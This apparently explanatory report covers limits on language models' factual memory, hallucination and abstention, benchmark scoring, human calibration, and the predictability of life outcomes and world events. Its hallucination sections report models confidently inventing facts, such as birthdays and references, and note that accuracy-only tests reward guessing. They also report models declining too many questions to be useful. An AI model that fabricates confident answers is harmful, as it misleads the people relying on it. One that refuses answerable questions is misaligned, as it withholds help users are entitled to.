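Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text, which they put at about 7 terabytes. That is roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times what the model can store. The real ratio may be higher, because 7 terabytes works out to less than half a byte per fragment, which is more like heavily compressed text than plain text. When the researchers trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised it until they reached capacity. With more text than that, the models began to learn reusable patterns and kept less about individual passages.

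### Whether better training raises the limit

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than these figures indicate. They studied transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They invented random facts with the same form as "Paris is the capital of France" and looked for the smallest model that could memorise all of them. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had and showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times. The model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each item, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

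Their own parameter counts are less encouraging. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 items, and the main part of the model needed only 4,617 parameters to memorise them. But the model also had a lookup table with a row of numbers for each item, and this table held 99 per cent of the parameters. With the table included, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, and the figure seemed to be levelling off.

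In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but made the table much smaller by using fewer items and more relations between them. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45, at which the model stored about 1.8 bits per parameter. Capacity was therefore still about 2 bits per parameter, even with 40 times as much training as Allen-Zhu and Li used. These were tiny models trained on invented facts, and larger ones might behave differently.

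Basareh and colleagues found that, except in the smallest datasets, a smaller model could memorise the same number of facts when some of them followed from others. For example, if you know someone's parent and that parent's mother, you can work out who their grandmother is.

### Rare facts and training cutoffs

Many facts do not follow from anything else. General knowledge is not enough to work out the year a particular museum opened. Even if someone can narrow it to a 500-year period, the exact year still takes about 9 bits to store.

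Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used facts like this to estimate the undisclosed size of some models. Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, so a model's score can be used to estimate its size. The 90 per cent range is about threefold in either direction, so a model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could easily have 350 billion or 3 trillion. Models that refuse to answer some questions will also look smaller than they are.

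Li also compared 100 models with known release dates and found no clear sign that newer models knew more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Small models have improved quickly at reasoning over the same period. This contrast fits the idea that better methods can compress a skill but not a list of unrelated facts.

Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. Basareh and colleagues point out that recall in that study was still improving at up to 1,000 passes. If longer training doubled capacity, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, half a trillion parameters might be enough. But Wikidata leaves out most of what people know about their own streets, families and jobs.

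When a model runs short of capacity, it loses rare facts first. Training on other text can erase a fact the model saw only a few times, while thousands of mentions keep reinforcing a common one. Storing a common fact also improves far more predictions than storing a rare one. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one piece of work for a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

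A model may keep the outline of a rare subject and lose the details. Li regularly asks new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest.

Making a model larger does not give it knowledge of events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The model is also likely to know less about events shortly before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years and the training text contains only the first reports. Other facts go out of date. If a town elects a new mayor after the cutoff, the model may have learned from hundreds of sentences naming the old mayor and none naming the new one. Developers can train a model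 again on newer text, but the retrained model will also have a cutoff.

### What search tools change

Many AI systems can search the web or a collection of documents, so the storage limit matters much less in practice. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that lookup succeeded for less popular facts that a model could not recall on its own. Search can also supply news from after the cutoff. Knowing where to find an answer takes much less storage than knowing the answer itself. A directory of a million ten-digit telephone numbers holds about 33 million bits, but a model can use it after learning little more than that it exists.

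Search can find only what someone has recorded and made available. If nobody saw the garden gate open, no search will reveal when it opened. A web search also will not find a hospital's private notes or the know-how that an experienced mechanic has never put into words.

Searching also requires some idea of what to look for, though a vague one is often enough because the first results can suggest a better search. If nothing suggests that a fact might matter, a model may answer from memory without searching. Similarly, a search engine would not have helped the couple planning an outdoor wedding unless they had thought to check for road closures. Some indirect evidence suggests that models tend to stay with familiar material. When Li had GPT-5 write quiz questions at different levels of obscurity, about 82 per cent were in the two easiest levels, whatever the instructions. Writing a quiz is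 different from searching, so this result does not show how often a search would miss something important.

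## How well people and models know what they do not know

Not knowing a fact does less harm to someone who realises they do not know it, because they can look it up, ask another person or decline to answer. People often overestimate how well they understand everyday things, and language models often answer questions they should decline. The best models became much better at this in 2026, but the one that recalls the most facts still gives false answers to about a fifth of the questions on one difficult test.

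### Calibration and accuracy

A person or model is calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains this with A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of rain every day. Another gives 80 per cent on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them. She gives 5 per cent on the other 80, and it rains on 4. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Knowledgeable people can also be badly calibrated, like a quiz player who is certain of all 100 answers but gets only 90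 right.

### How people rate their own understanding

The best-known evidence about people comes from studies that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the effect they found, describes their procedure. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to learn how to use a seven-point scale. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

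People tend to believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. After participants wrote explanations of how things such as zips work, they rated their understanding lower than they had before. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is probably because people can check whether they know a capital by trying to name it, but they rarely try to explain how a zip works.

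Researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children too, and *Too humble for words* describes the drop in ratings as a consistent finding. It is less clear how much of the drop reflects overconfidence. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. Participants may therefore begin by rating how well they can use a zip, and rate their grasp of the mechanism only after the task makes clear what the researchers meant. If so, part of the drop comes from a change in how they read the question.

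The ratings can't show how well calibrated people are, either, because a rating of five out of seven doesn't correspond to a set chance of being right. A forecast of 70 per cent does, so it can be compared with what happened.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* connects the illusion with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their abilities. Part of that effect is statistical, though researchers disagree about how much. People who do badly on a test have often been unlucky, so even unbiased estimates of their ability will tend to be higher than their scores. The paper also suggests that people may mistake what they could easily look up for their own knowledge, and predicts that search engines and AI will strengthen the illusion. This prediction seems plausible, particularly when a shallow explanation looks like a deep one.

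### Why language models make up facts

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

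Kalai and Vempala argue that some errors like this are to be expected from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which do not follow from anything else the model has read. They make several further assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements.
- Plausible false statements greatly outnumber true ones.
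- Nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement much more likely to be true than another.
- The model is calibrated as a predictor of text, so its probabilities for statements match, on average, how often such statements occur.

The argument starts with an estimate of how much the model has not seen. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a lake, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. The chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is then about 20 per cent. This method goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20 per cent of those in fresh text will give birthdays that the model has never seen.

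A good predictor of text must leave about 20 per cent of its probability for birthdays missing from its training data. It has no way to tell which of those dates are right, so it has to spread that probability over all possible dates, and for each person 364 out of 365 are wrong. When the model generates text by sampling from these probabilities, about a fifth of its birthday statements will therefore be false. The model may well be right about the facts that appeared once in the data, which are used only to estimate how many facts are missing.

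Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". They proved that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

share of false answers ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. If s is 20 per cent and the training text has 100 million examples, a calibrated model must give false answers at least 18 per cent of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent because the correction for sample size is larger.

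They also show that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Their argument uses a list in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and a program that sorts the true from the false using the model's own probabilities. If errors greatly outnumber true statements, a calibrated model makes false statements at a rate at least about twice the program's error rate. When nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the program is wrong half the time, so nearly all the birthdays the model states will be false. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

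The theory doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages, which means few should appear only once in the training text. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited storage capacity may be one cause, and that a model could avoid the problem by consulting a database.

### Abstention as a way out

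Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title suggests it. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to answer or act because confidence is too low. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but the theorem does not apply to it because it would predict ordinary text poorly.

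Later training can move a language model in this direction, because it rewards good answers rather than imitation of text. The model then loses the kind of calibration that the theorem assumes, but it can still be calibrated like a weather forecaster, so that 90 per cent of the answers it says it is 90 per cent sure of are right. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a model must choose between telling the truth and being honest about its uncertainty.

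Kalai and colleagues blame the continued guessing largely on how developers test their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Only one of the ten popular tests they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which favours guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their ratings can reward a confident made-up answer over "I don't know".

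Tests can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If a model is 60 per cent sure of its answer, its expected score from guessing is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Without the penalty, its expected score is 0.6, so it should guess. In general, when a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75 per cent when L is 3.

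Figures in OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model is more accurate by two percentage points. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

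Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether scoring discourages a simple way of reducing false answers. Four leading models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table shows the results when the models were not told how their answers would be scored. The shares of false answers are calculated from the published scores.

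| Model | Right, no check | False, no check | Right, with check | False, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the false answers, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. When the rule rewarded only right answers, they had the models pick the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score, whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

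The models were still overconfident when told the rule. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

### Recall and false answers in 2026

More recent models do better, though the model that is best at recalling facts is not the best at avoiding false answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

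Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, so it gives false answers to about 22 per cent of the questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it gets about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a false answer. Fable leads by 68 to 59 if there is no penalty, but Carbon leads by roughly 45 to 2 if each false answer loses 3 points. Someone who will check every answer might reasonably prefer Fable.

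Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of false answers among all responses that are not correct, including those where the model declines to answer. The rate is 11 per cent for Carbon and, by calculation, around two thirds for Fable. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4 per cent. The rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

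The net scores have risen quickly. Soon after the first version of the test appeared in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version, so the rise isn't due to easier questions.

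Some of the progress came without any gain in recall. In an early 2026 edition of the results, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56 per cent and a net score of 16. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55 per cent and a net score of 33, which means false answers fell from about 40 per cent to 22 per cent. Not all newer models followed this pattern. In a later edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 per cent but a net score of only 20, so about 37 per cent of its answers were false.

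General ability is a poor guide to how well a model knows what it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on it than several models that were stronger at general tasks.

Models can also abstain too much. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which each described 38.8 per cent of subjects acceptably. Llama abstained far more often and hallucinated on 30 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Gemma. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, which the paper regards as too many to be useful. Whether that is too many depends on how many of the declined questions they would have got right, which a count of refusals doesn't show. The paper also recommends that a model which declines should suggest where to find the answer, which would make abstaining less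 of a loss to the user.

### Reasoning, search and stated confidence

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps when the answer follows from information the model already has. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot produce a fact that the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

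Reasoning could still help a model recognise that it doesn't know, but whether it then abstains seems to depend on what its training rewarded. Of two reasoning models, o4-mini almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a similar contrast. With high-effort thinking, all six Jais 3 models usually abstained when they could not answer correctly, in both Arabic and English. Two of the three leading models they were compared with nearly always guessed. The developer tested its own models, so these results need independent confirmation.

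*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that rewards matter. Researchers rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The researchers could trade accuracy for fewer false answers by changing the size of the reward.

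Search reduces hallucination, but a model that can search still needs to know when to abstain. When a search finds nothing, a scoring rule that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

A model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to whether it is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, and the negative scores in the SimpleQA experiment also suggest overconfidence. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities it assigned to the options were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training. Those were the model's internal probabilities, which can differ from the confidence it expresses in words.

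A model may have better information about its own reliability than it reports. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries signals of whether its answer is accurate. Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question is a cruder way to get this information, but it needs no access to the model's internals. It misses errors that the model makes consistently. Claude Opus 4.5 still gave false answers to 20 per cent of the SimpleQA questions after this check.

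In practice, a model's decisions to answer should match the confidence that the user asks for, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A tester can tell the model to answer only if it is at least 90 per cent sure, check what share of its answers are right, and repeat this with other thresholds. A good result on trivia may not carry over to medical or legal questions, so the test questions should resemble those the model will get in use.

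Even a model that passes such a test can misjudge what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Every statement in the answer may be true, and the model's confidence in each may be justified, but the answer does not help the user.

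## How far human lives and world events can be predicted

A forecast can go wrong because the available information does not determine the outcome, or because the forecaster uses that information poorly. Researchers who tried to predict how children's lives would turn out mostly did little better than guessing the average, even with thousands of facts about each child. On questions about world events, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. Neither result directly shows how much of the remaining error a better forecaster could remove.

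### Irreducible error and learning error

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) separates the two problems with a standard result from statistics. Suppose a school wants to predict children's future grades from their records, and some children have identical records. Any method must make the same prediction for all of them. If the school measures mistakes by squaring them, the best prediction is the average grade that children with that record go on to get.

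Irreducible error is the error that remains even then, because children with the same record end up with different grades. Learning error is the extra error that arises when a method predicts something other than the group's average. If Y is a child's actual grade, P the prediction and M the average among children with the same record, then

average of (Y − P)² = average of (Y − M)² + average of (P − M)².

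The first term on the right is irreducible error and the second is learning error. Suppose half the children in a group later have a grade average of 2 and half have 4. The best prediction, 3, is wrong by 1 for every child, so the squared error is 1. A prediction of 3.5 is wrong by 1.5 for half the children and by 0.5 for the rest, so the average squared error is 1.25. A better method could remove the extra 0.25, but no method could remove the remaining 1 without new information that distinguishes the children.

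"Irreducible" error is therefore irreducible only with the present measurements. If the school found a question that separated the future 2s from the future 4s, the irreducible error would fall to zero. Records on more children would not reduce it, though they would help the school estimate the average of 3 more accurately.

Adding new questions may also raise learning error, even as it lowers irreducible error. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million different records, so in a study of a few thousand children hardly any two would match. The method then has to estimate each group's average from children who are only roughly similar.

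### The Fragile Families Challenge

Lundberg and colleagues wanted to explain the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families. The data came from a study of thousands of families with children born around 2000 in large cities. For each child, competitors had 12,942 pieces of information from birth to age nine, including survey answers from parents and teachers and cognitive test results. One task was to predict the child's grade average at 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. Competitors were given the grades of 2,121 children to learn from, and the organisers scored their predictions for other children.

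The best entry for grades had an R² of 0.19, meaning that its squared error was 19 per cent lower than if it had predicted the average for everyone. An R² of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The square root of the remaining 0.81 is 0.9, so the typical mistake was only about 10 per cent smaller than it would have been with no information about the child. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

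To find out why, the researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best entry's prediction, and some whose grades were close to it. The lead interviewer did not know the prediction or the grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards a convenient explanation.

Some of the interviews revealed important events after age nine. Bella's parents had both finished high school, married soon after her birth and had steady jobs. Her father then died, after the last survey the competitors could use. By 15 she was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she eventually dropped out. Charles went to school online and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term the study happened to measure, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead.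 He reported a grade average of 1.75, while the prediction was 3.15. His mother stopped this arrangement, and his grades recovered.

Other facts dated from before age nine, but the surveys had not asked about them. While Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

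The surveys also recorded some facts too coarsely. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. Other children who gave that answer may simply have had a distant parent, but Hennessey's mother fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her grade average was 1.25, but the prediction was 2.71.

These stories are plausible, but they can't show how much of the total error came from each source. A cause is easy to find once the outcome is known, and some children who lose a parent keep getting good grades. A single bad prediction also can't show whether the error was irreducible. The average for children with a record like Charles's might be 3.15 or 2.5, and nobody knows because the study includes far too few children like him.

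In the interviews, the researchers found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The influences that mattered were often peculiar to one family, such as a landlord who built a gym in the basement for a tenant's son. A survey that asked about every such influence would be enormous, and each question would apply to very few children.

Learning error was probably large as well. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 facts to the 1,000 most useful, and the model included only interactions between pairs, it would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children.

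### Hundreds of outcomes in one study

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from school suspensions to how often the child ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, varying the method, its settings and the number of facts it could use. They chose the best model using one set of families and scored it on another, because the best score among thousands of models is usually partly luck.

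The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The most predictable outcome, with an R² of 0.63, was whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent. Height reached 0.62 and household income 0.53. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. This may be because parents' lives are more settled, though the study can't confirm it.

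Complicated methods added very little. Cantrell and colleagues compared each chosen model with a simple one that used a single fact, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was 0.06. The gain was larger for height, where the chosen model scored 0.62 and a simple model using only the child's sex scored 0.33. However, a model that used both sex and the child's height relative to others at age nine also scored 0.62.

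These results are provisional and come from 2,121 families, half the sample. Cantrell and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis on the other half after peer review. They used standard methods, and a researcher who concentrated on one outcome might do better, as might newer methods, including models already trained on many other tables of data. The six-year gap makes the task harder than many practical ones, because social services often predict only weeks or months ahead. But the test was easier than real use in another way, since all the children grew up at the same time and the models never had to apply old patterns to a new generation.

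The automated procedure did about as well as the Challenge's winners on the outcomes that both projects tried to predict. Poor methods are therefore less likely to explain the low scores, but a shortage of data still could, because both projects relied on the same few thousand families.

### Births in the Netherlands

Dutch national registers cover millions of people, so researchers can use them to test whether more cases would improve predictions. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a contest to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. First, 147 researchers used a survey of 1,382 people. A smaller group then used registers of the whole population, which include details of income, family, housing and social networks.

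Most people do not have a child in any three-year period, so a model that never predicts a birth is right most of the time. The contest therefore scored models by F1 = 2pr/(p + r), which combines precision, p, and recall, r. Precision is the share of predicted births that happen, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicts. A perfect model scores 1.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
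| People in the training data | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share of people who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Best model's recall | 64% | 66% |
| Best model's precision | 55% | 91% |
| Best model's F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After the researchers reduced the share of births in the survey data to match the registers, the survey score fell to 0.63. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model had the lower squared error, even though it used fewer than 1,000 survey responses and the register model used 4 million register entries.

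The difference seems to arise largely because the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used this answer alone scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the survey entries beat it.

Training on more people improved the register model's score, but most of the gain came from the first 100,000. The model scored 0.50 with a training sample as small as the survey's and 0.59 with the full data. A language model trained further on people's life histories scored 0.57, as did another neural network designed for sequences of life events. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child. When different methods trained on plenty of data make the same mistakes, the cause is more likely to be missing information than poor learning, although the methods could share a weakness.

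Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well anyone could predict births. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and biological chance. Chance affected how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. With register-like data, a model given age, partnership and intentions scored 0.96 if contraceptive failure caused 1 per cent of births. It scored 0.88 if contraceptive failure caused 17 per cent, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.

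Real models fall well short of this ceiling, which is itself uncertain. The true ceiling may be lower because the simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as a couple splitting up unexpectedly. It could also be higher, because the simulation treats differences in fertility among people of the same age as pure chance, and medical tests might reveal some of those differences in advance.

### Language models without access to the news

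Forecasters of world events usually give probabilities, which researchers often grade with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show that it splits in the same way as the error in predicting grades. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

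(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the best forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Forecasts of 90 per cent and 50 per cent both have an expected score of 0.25. As with grades, the chance q depends on the available information. Someone who learns that a minister has signed a resignation letter has a different q from someone who has only read yesterday's paper.

Language models forecast rather poorly when they rely only on their training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from a prediction market, without search results or other context. On events after their training cutoffs, four Claude models had mean squared errors between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have given an error of about 0.216. The Claude models' errors were therefore 11 to 15 per cent lower, equivalent to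 an R² of 0.11 to 0.15, which is a little below the Challenge's result for grades. Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones.

Douven (2026), *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that fifteen models without web search were substantially less accurate than a prediction market, even when the market's forecast dated from the model's own training cutoff. Douven also found that some apparent skill was memory. The large commercial models seemed 35.8 per cent better than small ones that run on a personal computer across all the questions, but the gap was only 8.9 per cent on questions whose answers came after every model's cutoff.

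### AI systems and superforecasters

AI systems that search for current information do much better. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

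The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about regularly updated figures such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Cassi's program breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

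Finding no difference between superforecasters and AI systems doesn't prove that they are equal, and the human data in this comparison are thin. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute has since used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering later questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that steadily improving AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

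Tournaments provide more recent comparisons. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still put people ahead of AI models, and projected that AI would overtake its general community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals had beaten the AI entrants in every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In three of those four quarters, the margin was larger than chance would easily explain. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

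Winning a large forecasting tournament usually takes some luck, but it is harder to dismiss AI systems holding three of the top five places. While the contest was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) described such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests, even though its writer works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and had good reason to make more of them. A year earlier he doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close. He thinks their main advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

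### Beating the prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. ForecastBench's market questions included the current price, which the superforecasters also had. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) compared the forecasts of 527 entrants with the prices they were given. Of these entrants, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons.

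ForecastBench now uses an index on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates that an entrant who copied the market price would score about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price and 68.1 when they were, so they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged.

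Cassi's system and the superforecasters may still have a real advantage. Others had singled them out before the analysis, and when Dominus tested each separately, both beat the price by more than luck would readily explain. But the superforecasters' advantage was only 0.017 in Brier score, on 57 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a study needs about 350 settled forecasts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02.

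Trading profits are a poor substitute for such a test, because they depend on the timing and size of bets as well as on accurate probabilities, and a few large wins can hide many poor forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is not typical. In an earlier trial that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe, six language models traded on Kalshi for 57 days, and each lost between 16 and 31 per cent.

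### How much of the remaining error is removable

An AI system can beat every human forecaster and still be unable to improve without new information. Suppose that, on all the information anyone can get, an event has a 70 per cent chance. The best person says 50 per cent and the AI system says 70. The person's expected squared error is 0.25 and the system's is 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the person's learning error. Extra intelligence can't reduce the remaining 0.21 without new information. On real questions nobody knows the true probability, so nobody can tell from the winner's score how much of its error is removable. The institute points out that superforecasters are only a reference point and that AI may go well beyond them. That is possible, but beating superforecasters would not be evidence that AI will go well beyond them.

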